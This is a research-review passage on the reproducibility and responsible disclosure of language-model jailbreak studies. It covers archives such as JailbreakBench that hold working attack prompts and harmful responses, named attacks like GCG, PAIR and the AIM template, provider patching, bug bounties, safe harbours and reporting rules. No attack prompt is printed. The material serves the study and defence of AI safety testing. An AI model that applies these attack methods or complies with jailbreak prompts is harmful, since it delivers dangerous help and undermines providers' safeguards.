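Publishing prompts and responses lets other teams repeat an experiment and rescore its results. But it also gives working attacks to people who want harmful help, and it shows providers which prompts to block. If a provider blocks them, later re-runs test the patched system rather than the one in the original experiment.

### The argument for publishing

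Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, argue for publication and built a public archive. They complain that many teams withhold their prompts, and note that websites where users shared jailbreaks have gone offline. An archive gives researchers a stable basis for comparing attacks, and developers can use it to test defences.

They also give three reasons why the archive should do little harm:

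- Most jailbreak attacks already have public code, so attackers can generate prompts themselves.
- Search engines already lead to most of the information in the responses.
- Developers can train new models on the prompts, which should make those models safer.

The point about public code is fair for well-known attacks such as GCG and PAIR. It is weaker for the field as a whole, because Chu and colleagues found official code for only 44% of ordinary papers on jailbreaks and related topics. Running the code also takes skill and computing time, whereas anyone can paste in a finished prompt.

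The point about search engines applies better to the responses than to the prompts. Some prompts in the archive, such as AIM, are templates that a user can fill with any request, so someone could use them to ask for information that is not in the archive.

Researchers can rerun saved prompts to test defences, but the results may understate what an attacker could achieve. Chao and colleagues reran theirs against several defences, including one that randomly replaces 5% of the words with synonyms. With that defence, no saved attack succeeded more than 24% of the time. But the prompts came from searches on undefended models, and an attacker who knew about the defence could search again with it switched on. Chao and colleagues therefore treat such results as a lower bound on the worst case, and warn against judging a defence by the saved prompts alone.

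### What the archive contains

The archive has an entry for each harmful request, with the attack prompt, the model's response, the judge's verdict and the number of queries. It also records the attack's settings and overall success rate.

JailbreakBench requires teams to submit these artifacts to enter its leaderboard, according to its website. Ecosyste.ms' *JailbreakBench*, a copy of the project's instructions in an index of open-source software, lists the requirements. A team must provide prompts for 100 requests on each of two open-weight models, Vicuna-13B and Llama 2-7B, but can leave a request blank if it has no prompt for it. Results on two OpenAI model snapshots are optional. The team uploads its file by opening an issue on the project's public page, so the prompts become public before a maintainer reviews them.

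Submitters may not use the benchmark's own judge inside their attack, because the attack could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The maintainers can also check entries by hand and flag those with many false successes. One weakness is that each entry has only the final prompt for a request, so readers can't read the failed attempts, though they can see how many queries the attack made.

The archive has grown slowly. It had four attack methods in 2024, and Chu and colleagues counted five in their 2026 study. Ecosyste.ms data from August 2025 showed that the main code had last changed on April 4 of that year. The project had seven open issues then, but its owners had not made it read-only.

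Slow maintenance harms the leaderboard more than the archive. Both required models date from 2023, so a high rank is weak evidence of performance on newer models. The archived files remain useful, even those for gpt-4-0125-preview, an optional snapshot that OpenAI has since shut down.

### The objection to open archives

Chao and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers hesitate to release their prompts because others could misuse them. Chu and colleagues object to how JailbreakBench released its material, and describe repositories like it as "unguarded attack resources". JailbreakBench's 1,803 responses are in plain text under a permissive licence, with no access controls or warning about responsible use. The 2024 JailbreakBench paper discusses ethics, but people who download the files may never read it.

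The archive's instructions, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, support the complaint about warnings. They contain loading steps, an example about phishing, the licence and a citation request. JailbreakBench is typical in this respect, since only about two of the 31 benchmarks that Chu and colleagues examined had ethical guidance in their repositories.

The figure of 1,803 overstates the amount of harmful text, because the judge marked only 940 of the responses as successes. Chu and colleagues say these contain complete harmful outputs, but the benchmark limits responses to 150 tokens by default, or roughly 110 words. A phishing email would fit within that limit, but longer instructions would be cut off. The reusable prompts are probably a greater risk than the responses, at least while some models still comply with them.

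The maintainers don't seem to have published a reply. In 2024 they defended open access but didn't explain the missing warning. A warning wouldn't hinder researchers, though it would hardly stop anyone determined to misuse the files. In their checklist, Chu and colleagues ask for warnings and guidelines, but they don't ask benchmark teams to remove or lock their files. The two sides therefore disagree less about open access than the phrase "unguarded attack resources" suggests.

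### What happens after the provider finds out

Many researchers tell the provider about an attack before they publish it. Chao and colleagues shared their prompts and results with leading AI companies in advance.

The provider of a closed model has already received every prompt that researchers sent to its service, but it learns from disclosure which ones worked and what they have in common. It can then add a filter, which may lower the attack success rate on an existing snapshot. It can also train its next model to refuse such prompts, which leaves the old snapshot unchanged until the provider retires it.

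Chao and colleagues report a likely example. After they released their archive, GCG's success rate on two OpenAI models fell to about 5% in tests dated June 5, 2024. They think safety patches probably caused the drop. Both models were named snapshots, so a patch would have had to change something outside the models themselves, unless OpenAI altered a snapshot without renaming it.

This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The benchmark's final judge, Llama-3-70B, came out after the first version of the paper, so a change of judge could explain part of the fall. OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed a patch, and if it did make one, it could have been responding to the private disclosure, the public release or something unrelated.

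AIM may be another example. It failed on all 100 requests with both OpenAI snapshots, and Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had patched it because it was so popular. AIM had usually worked on GPT-4's older March 2023 snapshot. The drop in its success rate is consistent with a fix through training but doesn't prove one, because the earlier test used different questions.

A team that repeats an attack after disclosure can learn more by testing new prompts as well as the published ones. It would generate the new prompts by rerunning the original attack code on the same model snapshot, then compare the results for the two sets.

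| Published prompts | New prompts from the same attack | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still work | Work | No relevant change |
| Fail | Work | A narrow patch against the published prompts |
| Fail | Fail | A broader fix, or an original rate that was too high |
| Still work | Fail | A problem with the new search |

If both sets fail, only a test from before the patch can show whether the original rate was right. The simplest precaution is to have an independent team repeat the experiment before the original team reports the attack to the provider. That would delay the fix by however long the repeat takes, which is hard to justify for an attack that could cause serious harm.

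At the other extreme, two rounds of OpenAI's reward programme for biological risks placed all prompts, responses, findings and communications under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) made a similar offer with five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

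A jailbreak prompt that gets a model to answer every question could help someone make a weapon, so keeping it secret is easy to defend. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from reproducing a successful attack or testing whether OpenAI's fix works against variations of it.

### Access on request

For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) published their code, 448 jailbreak prompts, 161 harmful requests and human labels for the responses. They keep the responses themselves in a restricted folder, and anyone who wants to read them must explain why and get the team's approval.

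If a team publishes its labels but shares the responses only on request, anyone can recalculate the success rates without reading harmful text. Checking whether the labels are right still requires the responses, and the team may refuse a critic or stop answering email when its members change jobs. A university library or an archive with written access rules would be a more dependable place to keep them.

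Yu and colleagues restricted the responses but not the prompts, even though the prompts are what an attacker would reuse. The choice makes sense because the prompts were already circulating online. A team with a new attack might reasonably publish the responses and restrict the prompts.

### Releasing later, or releasing less

A team can also publish its results first and its prompts later. In computer security, researchers usually keep a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period after reporting it, often 90 days. HarmBench, whose test set several studies in this report used, had a similar but shorter delay. Its paper appeared in February 2024, and its jailbreak prompts followed by February 26.

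Delaying publication gives the provider time to protect users, but it can also prevent other teams from reproducing the result. By the time they get the prompts, the provider may have patched or withdrawn the model. A 90-day delay, for example, is longer than the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises before retiring a public model. Delays work better for open-weight models, because other teams can still run the original version.

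Researchers can also publish the responses with the dangerous details removed. Readers can then see that the model didn't refuse, but they can't judge whether the missing part was accurate or useful. Readers had the same problem with the Scots Gaelic response because only its opening was printed. A judge that rates specificity would also score the edited text too low. Other teams therefore can't rescore edited responses, though they are still useful as illustrations.

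### Proving that a withheld file hasn't changed

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. A team could withhold a prompt p and publish

$$h=\mathrm{SHA256}(r\,\Vert\,p)$$

Here SHA256 is a standard hash function, r is a long random string that the team keeps secret, and ‖ means joining the two texts. If the team later gives r and p to a reviewer, the reviewer can recalculate h and confirm that the prompt is the one the team had when it published. If the hash didn't include r, an outsider could guess likely prompts, such as known templates, and hash each one until they found a match.

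If the team hashes each prompt separately, it can reveal one without revealing the rest. If it publishes the hashes before the experiment and reports a result for every hash, it can't quietly drop the prompts that fail. The same method works for responses and verdicts.

A hash can prove that a file is unchanged, but not that the prompt worked or that the response came from the named model. No well-documented jailbreak study seems to have used hashes for withheld prompts, although file archives routinely use them for public files. For example, *SoK* (2025), which compares at least 13 jailbreak attacks and five defences, has its files on the Zenodo archive with a hash that lets users check their downloads. The hash uses MD5, an older function that is adequate for detecting damaged downloads but would be a poor choice for withheld prompts, because a dishonest team could prepare two different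 files with the same MD5 hash.

### Letting a third party repeat the test

A trusted third party could receive the full material in confidence, repeat the experiment and publish only the result. The closest working example is artifact evaluation, in which reviewers appointed by a conference try out a paper's code and data. The files for *SoK* were deposited for this purpose at IEEE S&P 2026, a leading security conference, and Yu and colleagues prepared theirs for USENIX Security 2024.

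Artifact evaluation can check much less than a full reproduction would. Yu and colleagues' instructions allow two minutes of computing time for generating new responses. Pairing every prompt with every request would give 72,128 combinations for each of three models, so two minutes covers only a tiny sample. This step should produce a set of response files, but there is no success rate to match. Reviewers then recalculate the published statistics from the original labels. A paper could pass these steps even if its jailbreaks no longer worked or its labels were wrong.

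For a stronger check, the third party could generate new responses on the original model snapshot and score them itself. It would need permission to send harmful requests and would have to finish before the provider patched the model.

### Account bans and legal protection

Independent testers often lack that permission. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms of service generally prohibited jailbreaking, even for research. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect them, so readers can't check how common such bans were. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

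Two members of the team, Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey, also helped create JailbreakBench, so they have a stake in open testing. The study's account of researchers' experiences draws on informal discussions among colleagues, so it can show that bans happened and that people feared them, but not what share of researchers they affected.

An account ban can stop an experiment halfway and prevent the same team from repeating it later. Longpre and colleagues report that fear of a ban leads some researchers to share their findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce. Others test Llama models because they can run them on their own computers, where no provider can ban them.

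Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The second is a technical safe harbour, in which the company also promises not to suspend their accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal. Universities or non-profits could vet applicants and give them traceable access keys to keep criminals from posing as researchers. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

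After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for conventional security research but kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Stanford HAI, which summarised the study for policymakers, stresses that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

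In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of no longer prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law.

The new framework protects researchers only from organisations that adopt it. HackerOne defines a safe harbour as an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith research and won't take legal action over it. A provider could keep that promise and still suspend the account of a researcher who sends it hundreds of jailbreak prompts.

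## Which versioning and reporting rules would make results repeatable?

A researcher who is free to repeat an experiment still needs to know exactly what the first team did. Four recent papers propose rules for recording this, each focusing on the failures found in its own study.

| What to record | Evertz and colleagues | Beyer and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
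| Target model | Exact version, access method and access date; for open-weight models, file revision and quantisation | Quantisation, tokenisation and chat template | Model and tokeniser versions, numerical precision, system prompt, seeds | – |
| Attempts | – | Same budget or same success rate for every attack | Limits, stopping rules and every call; results at several budgets | – |
| Judge | Whether a model judged, with a sample checked by hand | Several common judges, with about 100 responses checked by hand | Version, instructions, scoring code, human labels | – |
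| Uncertainty | – | Error margins; full test sets | Several complete runs; outcome of each request | – |
| Software | Description of the whole procedure | Code or full description of the judge | Code version | Fixed library versions, a working example, installation and data guides |

A paper could follow any one of these lists and its results could still be impossible to repeat. For example, only Evertz and colleagues ask for the access date, and only Chu and colleagues cover software libraries.

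Nguyen and colleagues have the most complete list of what to report, but their own study doesn't fully follow it. They print all 50 requests in the order tested and give seven settings for the Llama 2 and Vicuna models they ran through Ollama, but they omit the numerical precision, which their list requires. In the secret-key test by Evertz and colleagues, the attack success rate for one Ollama model ranged from 14% to 70% depending on its precision.

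### What a version name and a date can do

The exact version name is enough for readers to test the same model while the provider still offers that snapshot. The access date helps if the paper gives only an alias, or if the provider changes something around the model. Readers can then compare the date with the provider's change log, where, as Evertz and colleagues note, minor updates often appear without a new version name. Once the provider retires the snapshot, readers can still identify the model from the name and date, but they can no longer test it.

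For open-weight models, the equivalent of a snapshot name is a commit hash, which identifies one exact revision of the files. Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct in June 2024 without renaming it, and the new version did much better on standard tests. Microsoft published scores for both versions and named the revision, so readers can tell which version a paper tested if it gives the hash rather than only the model's name.

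A team that tests a closed model can add an open-weight model as a second target. Other researchers can then rerun that part of the experiment even after the closed model is withdrawn. If they get the same result, the code, requests and scoring probably work as described, but the match doesn't confirm the result for the closed model. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed extended, or probably extended, at least some findings to untested models.

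Saved responses also survive a retirement, but they can't show how the retired model would have responded to a new attack.

### Counting attempts

Beyer and colleagues want papers to compare attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ask for results at several budgets, with separate counts for calls to the target, the helper model and the judge. They also want a baseline with the same number of tries, so if an attack gets five tries per request, researchers should also send the unaltered request five times.

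Results at several budgets would have shown that the ranking of DeepInception and iterative rewriting depended on the number of tries, which a comparison at a single shared budget could not show.

A team doesn't need a new experiment for each budget. If it makes N independent tries at a request and c of them succeed, the chance that K tries picked at random include at least one success is

$$1-\binom{N-c}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K}$$

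With two successes in five tries, the chance of at least one success is 40% for one try, 70% for two and 90% for three. Averaging these figures over all requests gives the ASR at each budget. The formula works only if the team continues after the first success, and it doesn't suit attacks such as PAIR, where each try depends on the previous one.

### How far a hand check can vouch for a judge

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and a version of StrongREJECT, on about 5.3 million responses. The judges' disagreement reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Reporting both judges' results would alert readers to the disagreement but wouldn't show which judge was right. To check that, Beyer and colleagues suggest having people review about 100 responses whenever a paper introduces a new attack or defence.

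A check of that size can catch a badly unsuitable judge, but it can't prove that a judge is good enough for an attack with many tries. Suppose people label 50 of the 100 responses as failures, and the judge labels all 50 the same way. Its true rate of false successes could still be about 6%. At that rate, if its mistakes are independent, an attack that makes five tries per request and fails every time would still be scored as successful on about 27% of requests. Beyer and colleagues therefore also recommend reading the apparent successes, particularly for attacks with many tries.

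For the check, Nguyen and colleagues want a representative sample of the responses, plus cases on which judges disagree. They also want papers to report whether the labellers knew which attack had produced each response.

The rules should also cover response length. Beyer and colleagues prefer to let the model finish and judge the complete response, which is what a real user would see.

### A filled-in record

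The record below combines the four lists with the previous section's precautions for withheld material. The experiment is imaginary, and every name and number is invented except JailbreakBench and its 100 requests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Closed target | examplechat-2026-05-12, a dated snapshot; the service returned this name with every response |
| Access | Provider's own API, ordinary account, September 1–3, 2026; no system prompt sent; provider's filters unknown |
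| Open-weight target | OpenExample-30B, revision 7c1e9d2, 16-bit, standard chat template, ServeKit 3.2 on two graphics processors |
| Settings | Open-weight target: temperature 1, seeds 1 to 3. Closed target: provider's defaults, because it accepts neither setting. Both: up to 4,000 tokens per response; none reached the limit |
| Attack code | Release 1.2, in a container with all library versions fixed; helper model OpenExample-8B, revision 90ab3f1 |
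| Requests | JailbreakBench, all 100, file version and hash given; none excluded |
| Attempts | Five separate rewrites per request, one response to each, no early stopping; 11 calls failed and worked when repeated |
| Baseline | Unaltered request sent five times: at least one success on 4 requests (closed) and 9 (open-weight) |
| Judge | OpenJudge-13B, revision 4de8810, temperature 0, instructions and scoring code published; two people confirmed at least one response behind every success |
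| Complete runs | Closed: 61, 64 and 58 successes; 27 requests changed verdict between runs. Open-weight: 72, 70 and 74; 21 changed |
| Result with five tries | Closed: 61% (95% interval for similar requests, 51% to 71%). Open-weight: 72% (63% to 81%) |
| Expected range for one repeat on the same requests | Closed: 54% to 68%. Open-weight: 66% to 78% |
| Public | Code, request-level verdicts, hashes of all prompts and responses |
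| Withheld | Attack prompts and full responses; a university archive decides on access |

The last two rows of figures measure different things. The 95% interval shows how far the ASR might move with a different set of similar requests. It uses the simple formula for a proportion and is slightly too wide here because each request ran three times.

The expected range is for a second team that reuses the 100 requests. To calculate it, the first team needs the variance of each request's verdicts, s_i², across its three runs. This is 0 if all three verdicts agree and 1/3 if one differs. The standard deviation of the ASR from run to run is then approximately

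$$\hat\sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^2}$$

For the closed target, 27 requests changed verdict, so the sum is 9 and the standard deviation is 3 points. The second team compares one new run with the average of three old ones, which gives a margin of 1.96 × 3 × √(1 + 1/3), or about 7 points. If it gets 50%, the difference is probably not due to chance alone. Without the number of requests that changed verdict, the team would have to use a much wider margin, because three totals alone give a poor estimate of the usual spread.

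If the provider retires examplechat in December, a second team can still rerun the open-weight half and, with the archive's permission, rescore the closed model's responses, but it can no longer collect new responses to check the 61%.

### One test framework for everyone

Besides recording what they did, teams can use a shared test framework (often called a harness) so that they all follow the same procedure. HarmBench combines a test set with attack code and a judge. Fang and colleagues use one library for the steps most attacks share, such as calling the models and judging the responses, and add only the code specific to each attack.

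This removes many accidental differences, but it also spreads any mistake to every user. Chat models use special tokens to mark where a message begins and ends. People typing into a chat window normally can't enter these tokens, so a search for attack strings should exclude them. Beyer and colleagues found that HarmBench and nanoGCG, a widely used version of GCG, often fail to exclude them. Papers that rely on these tools may therefore count attacks that nobody could carry out in practice.

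The fault in nanoGCG's filter may change the attack success rate (ASR) very little. In a test on Llama 3.1, the ASR was 78% with the original filter and 77% with a corrected one. But another small coding error, mishandling an invisible whitespace token, reduced GCG's ASR against Llama 2 by 28%. An error like that in a shared framework would make the attack look weak in every paper that used the framework, though the maintainers could also correct it for everyone. Papers need to give the framework's version so that readers know which results came before the correction.

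Using one judge for every result creates the same risk. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o to score 30 attacks on ten models, so a bias in GPT-4o could affect all 300 results.

A framework also helps only if researchers use it, and they have many to choose from. Fang and colleagues mention EasyJailbreak, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT as well as their own. *SoK* adds Security Cube, which uses seven measures for attacks, three for defences and four for judges. *SoK* also criticises earlier frameworks for ignoring whether an attack's results are stable from run to run.

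Beyer and colleagues say that many researchers still write their own code because the shared tools are inflexible, unreliable or hard to learn. They add that nobody guarantees the tools will last, since universities give little credit for maintaining software. These are the impressions of a team that has built its own toolbox.

### The industry's version

The most complete industry framework so far is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. It uses 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and tests eight open-weight models with and without attacks. Its main measure is the resilience gap, RG, calculated from the share of responses that don't violate the benchmark's safety standard (the non-violating rate, NVR):

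$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

Under attack, the rate of unsafe responses rose by an average of 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have detected the attacks and refused, or failed to interpret the disguised requests.

The benchmark's organisers found that their automated judges tended to call safe responses unsafe. Subtracting the two rates removes part of this error. If a judge correctly flags a share TPR of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, and both shares are the same with and without an attack, then

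$$\text{measured gap}=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\times\text{true gap}$$

Suppose a judge flags 95% of unsafe responses and 8% of safe ones. If the true rate of unsafe responses rose from 4% to 12%, the measured rate would rise from 11.5% to 18.4%. Both measured rates are far too high, but the gap of 7 points between them is close to the true gap of 8. If the attacks also made safe responses look more suspicious, so that the judge flagged 12% of them instead of 8%, the measured gap would be 10.5 points. The gap is more trustworthy than either rate as long as the attacks don't change the judge's error rates.

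Using a shared judge can also leave gaps in the results. The organisers excluded one of the 12 attacks because of a limitation in their evaluator, so the published figures don't measure how well that attack works.

Outsiders can't repeat the test because MLCommons withholds the prompts, the attack code and the detailed settings, and reserves the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. This limits misuse and makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test, but the public has to rely on reviewers chosen by an organisation whose contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. All eight targets are open-weight models, so those reviewers should at least be able to rerun the experiment after several years.

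The makers of a test set can stop models from learning it by keeping the prompts secret or, as Beyer and colleagues propose, by publishing new requests every few months. New requests make it harder to compare results over time, unless researchers also rerun older models on each new set.

### What governments and conferences ask for

In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models automatically. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as the guide is titled, says consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The guide is voluntary, and comments closed on March 31.

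The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). The network consists of government AI institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to score all models by the same criteria, check automated scores against human judgements, and record every change they make to a test and its effect. These rules would suit jailbreak experiments, but the document explicitly leaves out safeguard testing and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

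The same document cites a stronger rule in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to show that their model evaluations are reproducible. Developers can do this with internal records, so the rule might not help outsiders.

Two other proposals address parts of the record. *EvalCards* (2025), a standard format for reporting test results, would list the prompting method used to produce each score. In AI 800-3, NIST recommends a statistical model that can often estimate uncertainty more precisely than current methods. NIST demonstrated it on 22 leading language models, using three tests of knowledge and reasoning, but did not include jailbreaks.

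Conferences could enforce such rules more directly, because researchers need their papers accepted. The leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR already have reproducibility guidelines, but Beyer and colleagues consider them too general and too easy to overlook. They want each subfield to have mandatory rules and reviewers to consistently reject papers that break them. Rules for jailbreak research could require papers to report the judge's instructions or the attempt budget, which a general checklist might omit.

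It is much easier to check that a paper reports an item than to check that the item is correct. A reviewer can see at once whether the paper names a model snapshot, but would have to rerun the code to discover that it used a different one.

### Have repositories improved?

Chu and colleagues offer a checklist aimed at the faults they met most often. They ask teams to pin the version of every important library, provide a short runnable example, explain the data format, avoid file paths specific to their own computers and retest the code from time to time. They also suggest using a container.

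OpenAI's library caused errors in six repositories. Pinning its version would have prevented them in four, but not in the two that mixed old and new commands. Pinning also can't protect code that depends on an outside service, because even a perfectly preserved container fails if the provider no longer accepts its requests. The checklist doesn't ask for an expected result, but teams could easily add one, such as the verdicts on ten requests to an open-weight model. Users could then check both that the code runs and that it gives the expected answers.

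Runnability showed no significant improvement up to 2024 (p = 0.82). The table gives the figures by the half-year in which the benchmarks appeared.

| Period | Benchmarks | Code that ran | Usable installation guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Second half of 2023 | 9 | 87.5% | 100% |
| First half of 2024 | 16 | 83.3% | 100% |
| Second half of 2024 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

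These percentages apparently leave out benchmarks without code, and they include code that ran only after repairs. Chu and colleagues report a significant improvement in installation guides (p = 0.007), but it seems to depend on one early repository without a usable guide. The study ended before any of the four lists of rules appeared, so it can't show whether they work.

A slightly later table of well-known attacks in *SoK* lists public code for all nine attacks from 2023, 14 of 17 from 2024 and five of eight from 2025. The decline could be due to chance. Some recent teams may have released their code later, and older attacks may have become well known partly because their code was available. Still, the table is not evidence that sharing has become more common.

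Researchers have some incentive to publish code that works. In the study by Chu and colleagues, benchmarks with runnable code had significantly more citations per day than those without accessible code. Benchmarks whose code needed repairs had no such advantage. But well-known researchers also attract more citations, and the study can't separate the two effects. Measures of code quality showed no link with citations.

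No study seems to have tested whether jailbreak papers that follow a checklist are easier to reproduce. A conference could find out by requiring a complete record from half of its accepted papers, chosen at random, and paying independent teams to repeat experiments from both halves.

### Which rules a small group can afford

Recording the version name, the date and the judge's instructions costs almost nothing, and saving every response costs little more. These two habits would prevent many of the failures described in earlier sections, so a small budget doesn't justify skipping them.

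Human checks take longer but are still manageable. In the imaginary experiment, two people would each have to confirm 399 successes, which would take each person about 13 hours at two minutes per success.

Repeating complete runs can take much more computation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, with its default settings, needs 256,000 forward passes (calculations of the next token's probabilities) per request, so one run on 100 requests takes 25.6 million. PAIR can use 60 responses per request from each of the target, the helper model and the judge, which makes up to 54,000 responses for three runs on 100 requests.

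Beyer and colleagues accept that small test sets let poorly funded groups try out ideas, and that 50 requests can be enough to show a very large effect. But they also point out that the work one team saves this way can make more work for others. If every paper picks its own 50 requests, later researchers have to rerun all the older attacks before they can compare them with a new one.

As a compromise, Beyer and colleagues propose that each test set include a small official subset for development and a full version for main claims. Groups without the resources to run the full version would at least all use the same requests. This risks leading reviewers to accept the subset as sufficient, and Beyer and colleagues want the test's documentation to specify which claims each version can support.

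A small group can also save money by doing only two complete runs, which are enough for a rough estimate of the spread. With two runs, s_i² is 1/2 for each request whose verdict changed. If 18 of 100 changed, the sum is 9 and the standard deviation is again 3 points. A group that can't afford a second run on every target could repeat the experiment only on the open-weight target and say so.

Detailed rules can put small teams at a disadvantage. Chu and colleagues warn that public criticism of code quality may be unfair to researchers without engineers to help them. Conferences could reduce the burden by requiring only the essentials, such as a model version and saved verdicts, and recommending extras, such as a container that someone maintains for years.

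### What only providers can supply

Even in the best record, researchers have to list the provider's filters as unknown. The provider could help fill this gap with a public change log, without revealing how its filters work. For example, it could report that a filter for cyber requests changed on September 2 and that the model stayed the same. A team that ran a test from September 1 to 3 would then know to analyse each day's results separately.

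Attackers might use such a log to decide when to try again. Publishing the entries a few weeks late would reduce that risk without hindering most reproductions, which take place long after the original experiment.

Providers could also return a version fingerprint with each response, a short code calculated from everything that can affect the answer, including the model, filters, hidden instructions and serving software. If two responses carried different codes, the researcher would know that something had changed and could check the change log for the cause. If the service rerouted a request to another model, the code would also have to identify that model.

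Even with a fingerprint, researchers could repeat a test on a retired model only if providers let them send it requests with the original filters and instructions in place. Keeping every old model constantly available would be expensive, but a provider could load a retired model for a few days twice a year and run all approved experiments together. The delay would rarely matter to a team that only wants to repeat a test.

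Researchers could then rerun the original prompts on the original model and settle some disputes that saved responses leave open. The provider would still control access and have an interest in the results. An independent body, such as one of the government AI institutes, could choose the experiments and publish the results whether or not they suited the provider.
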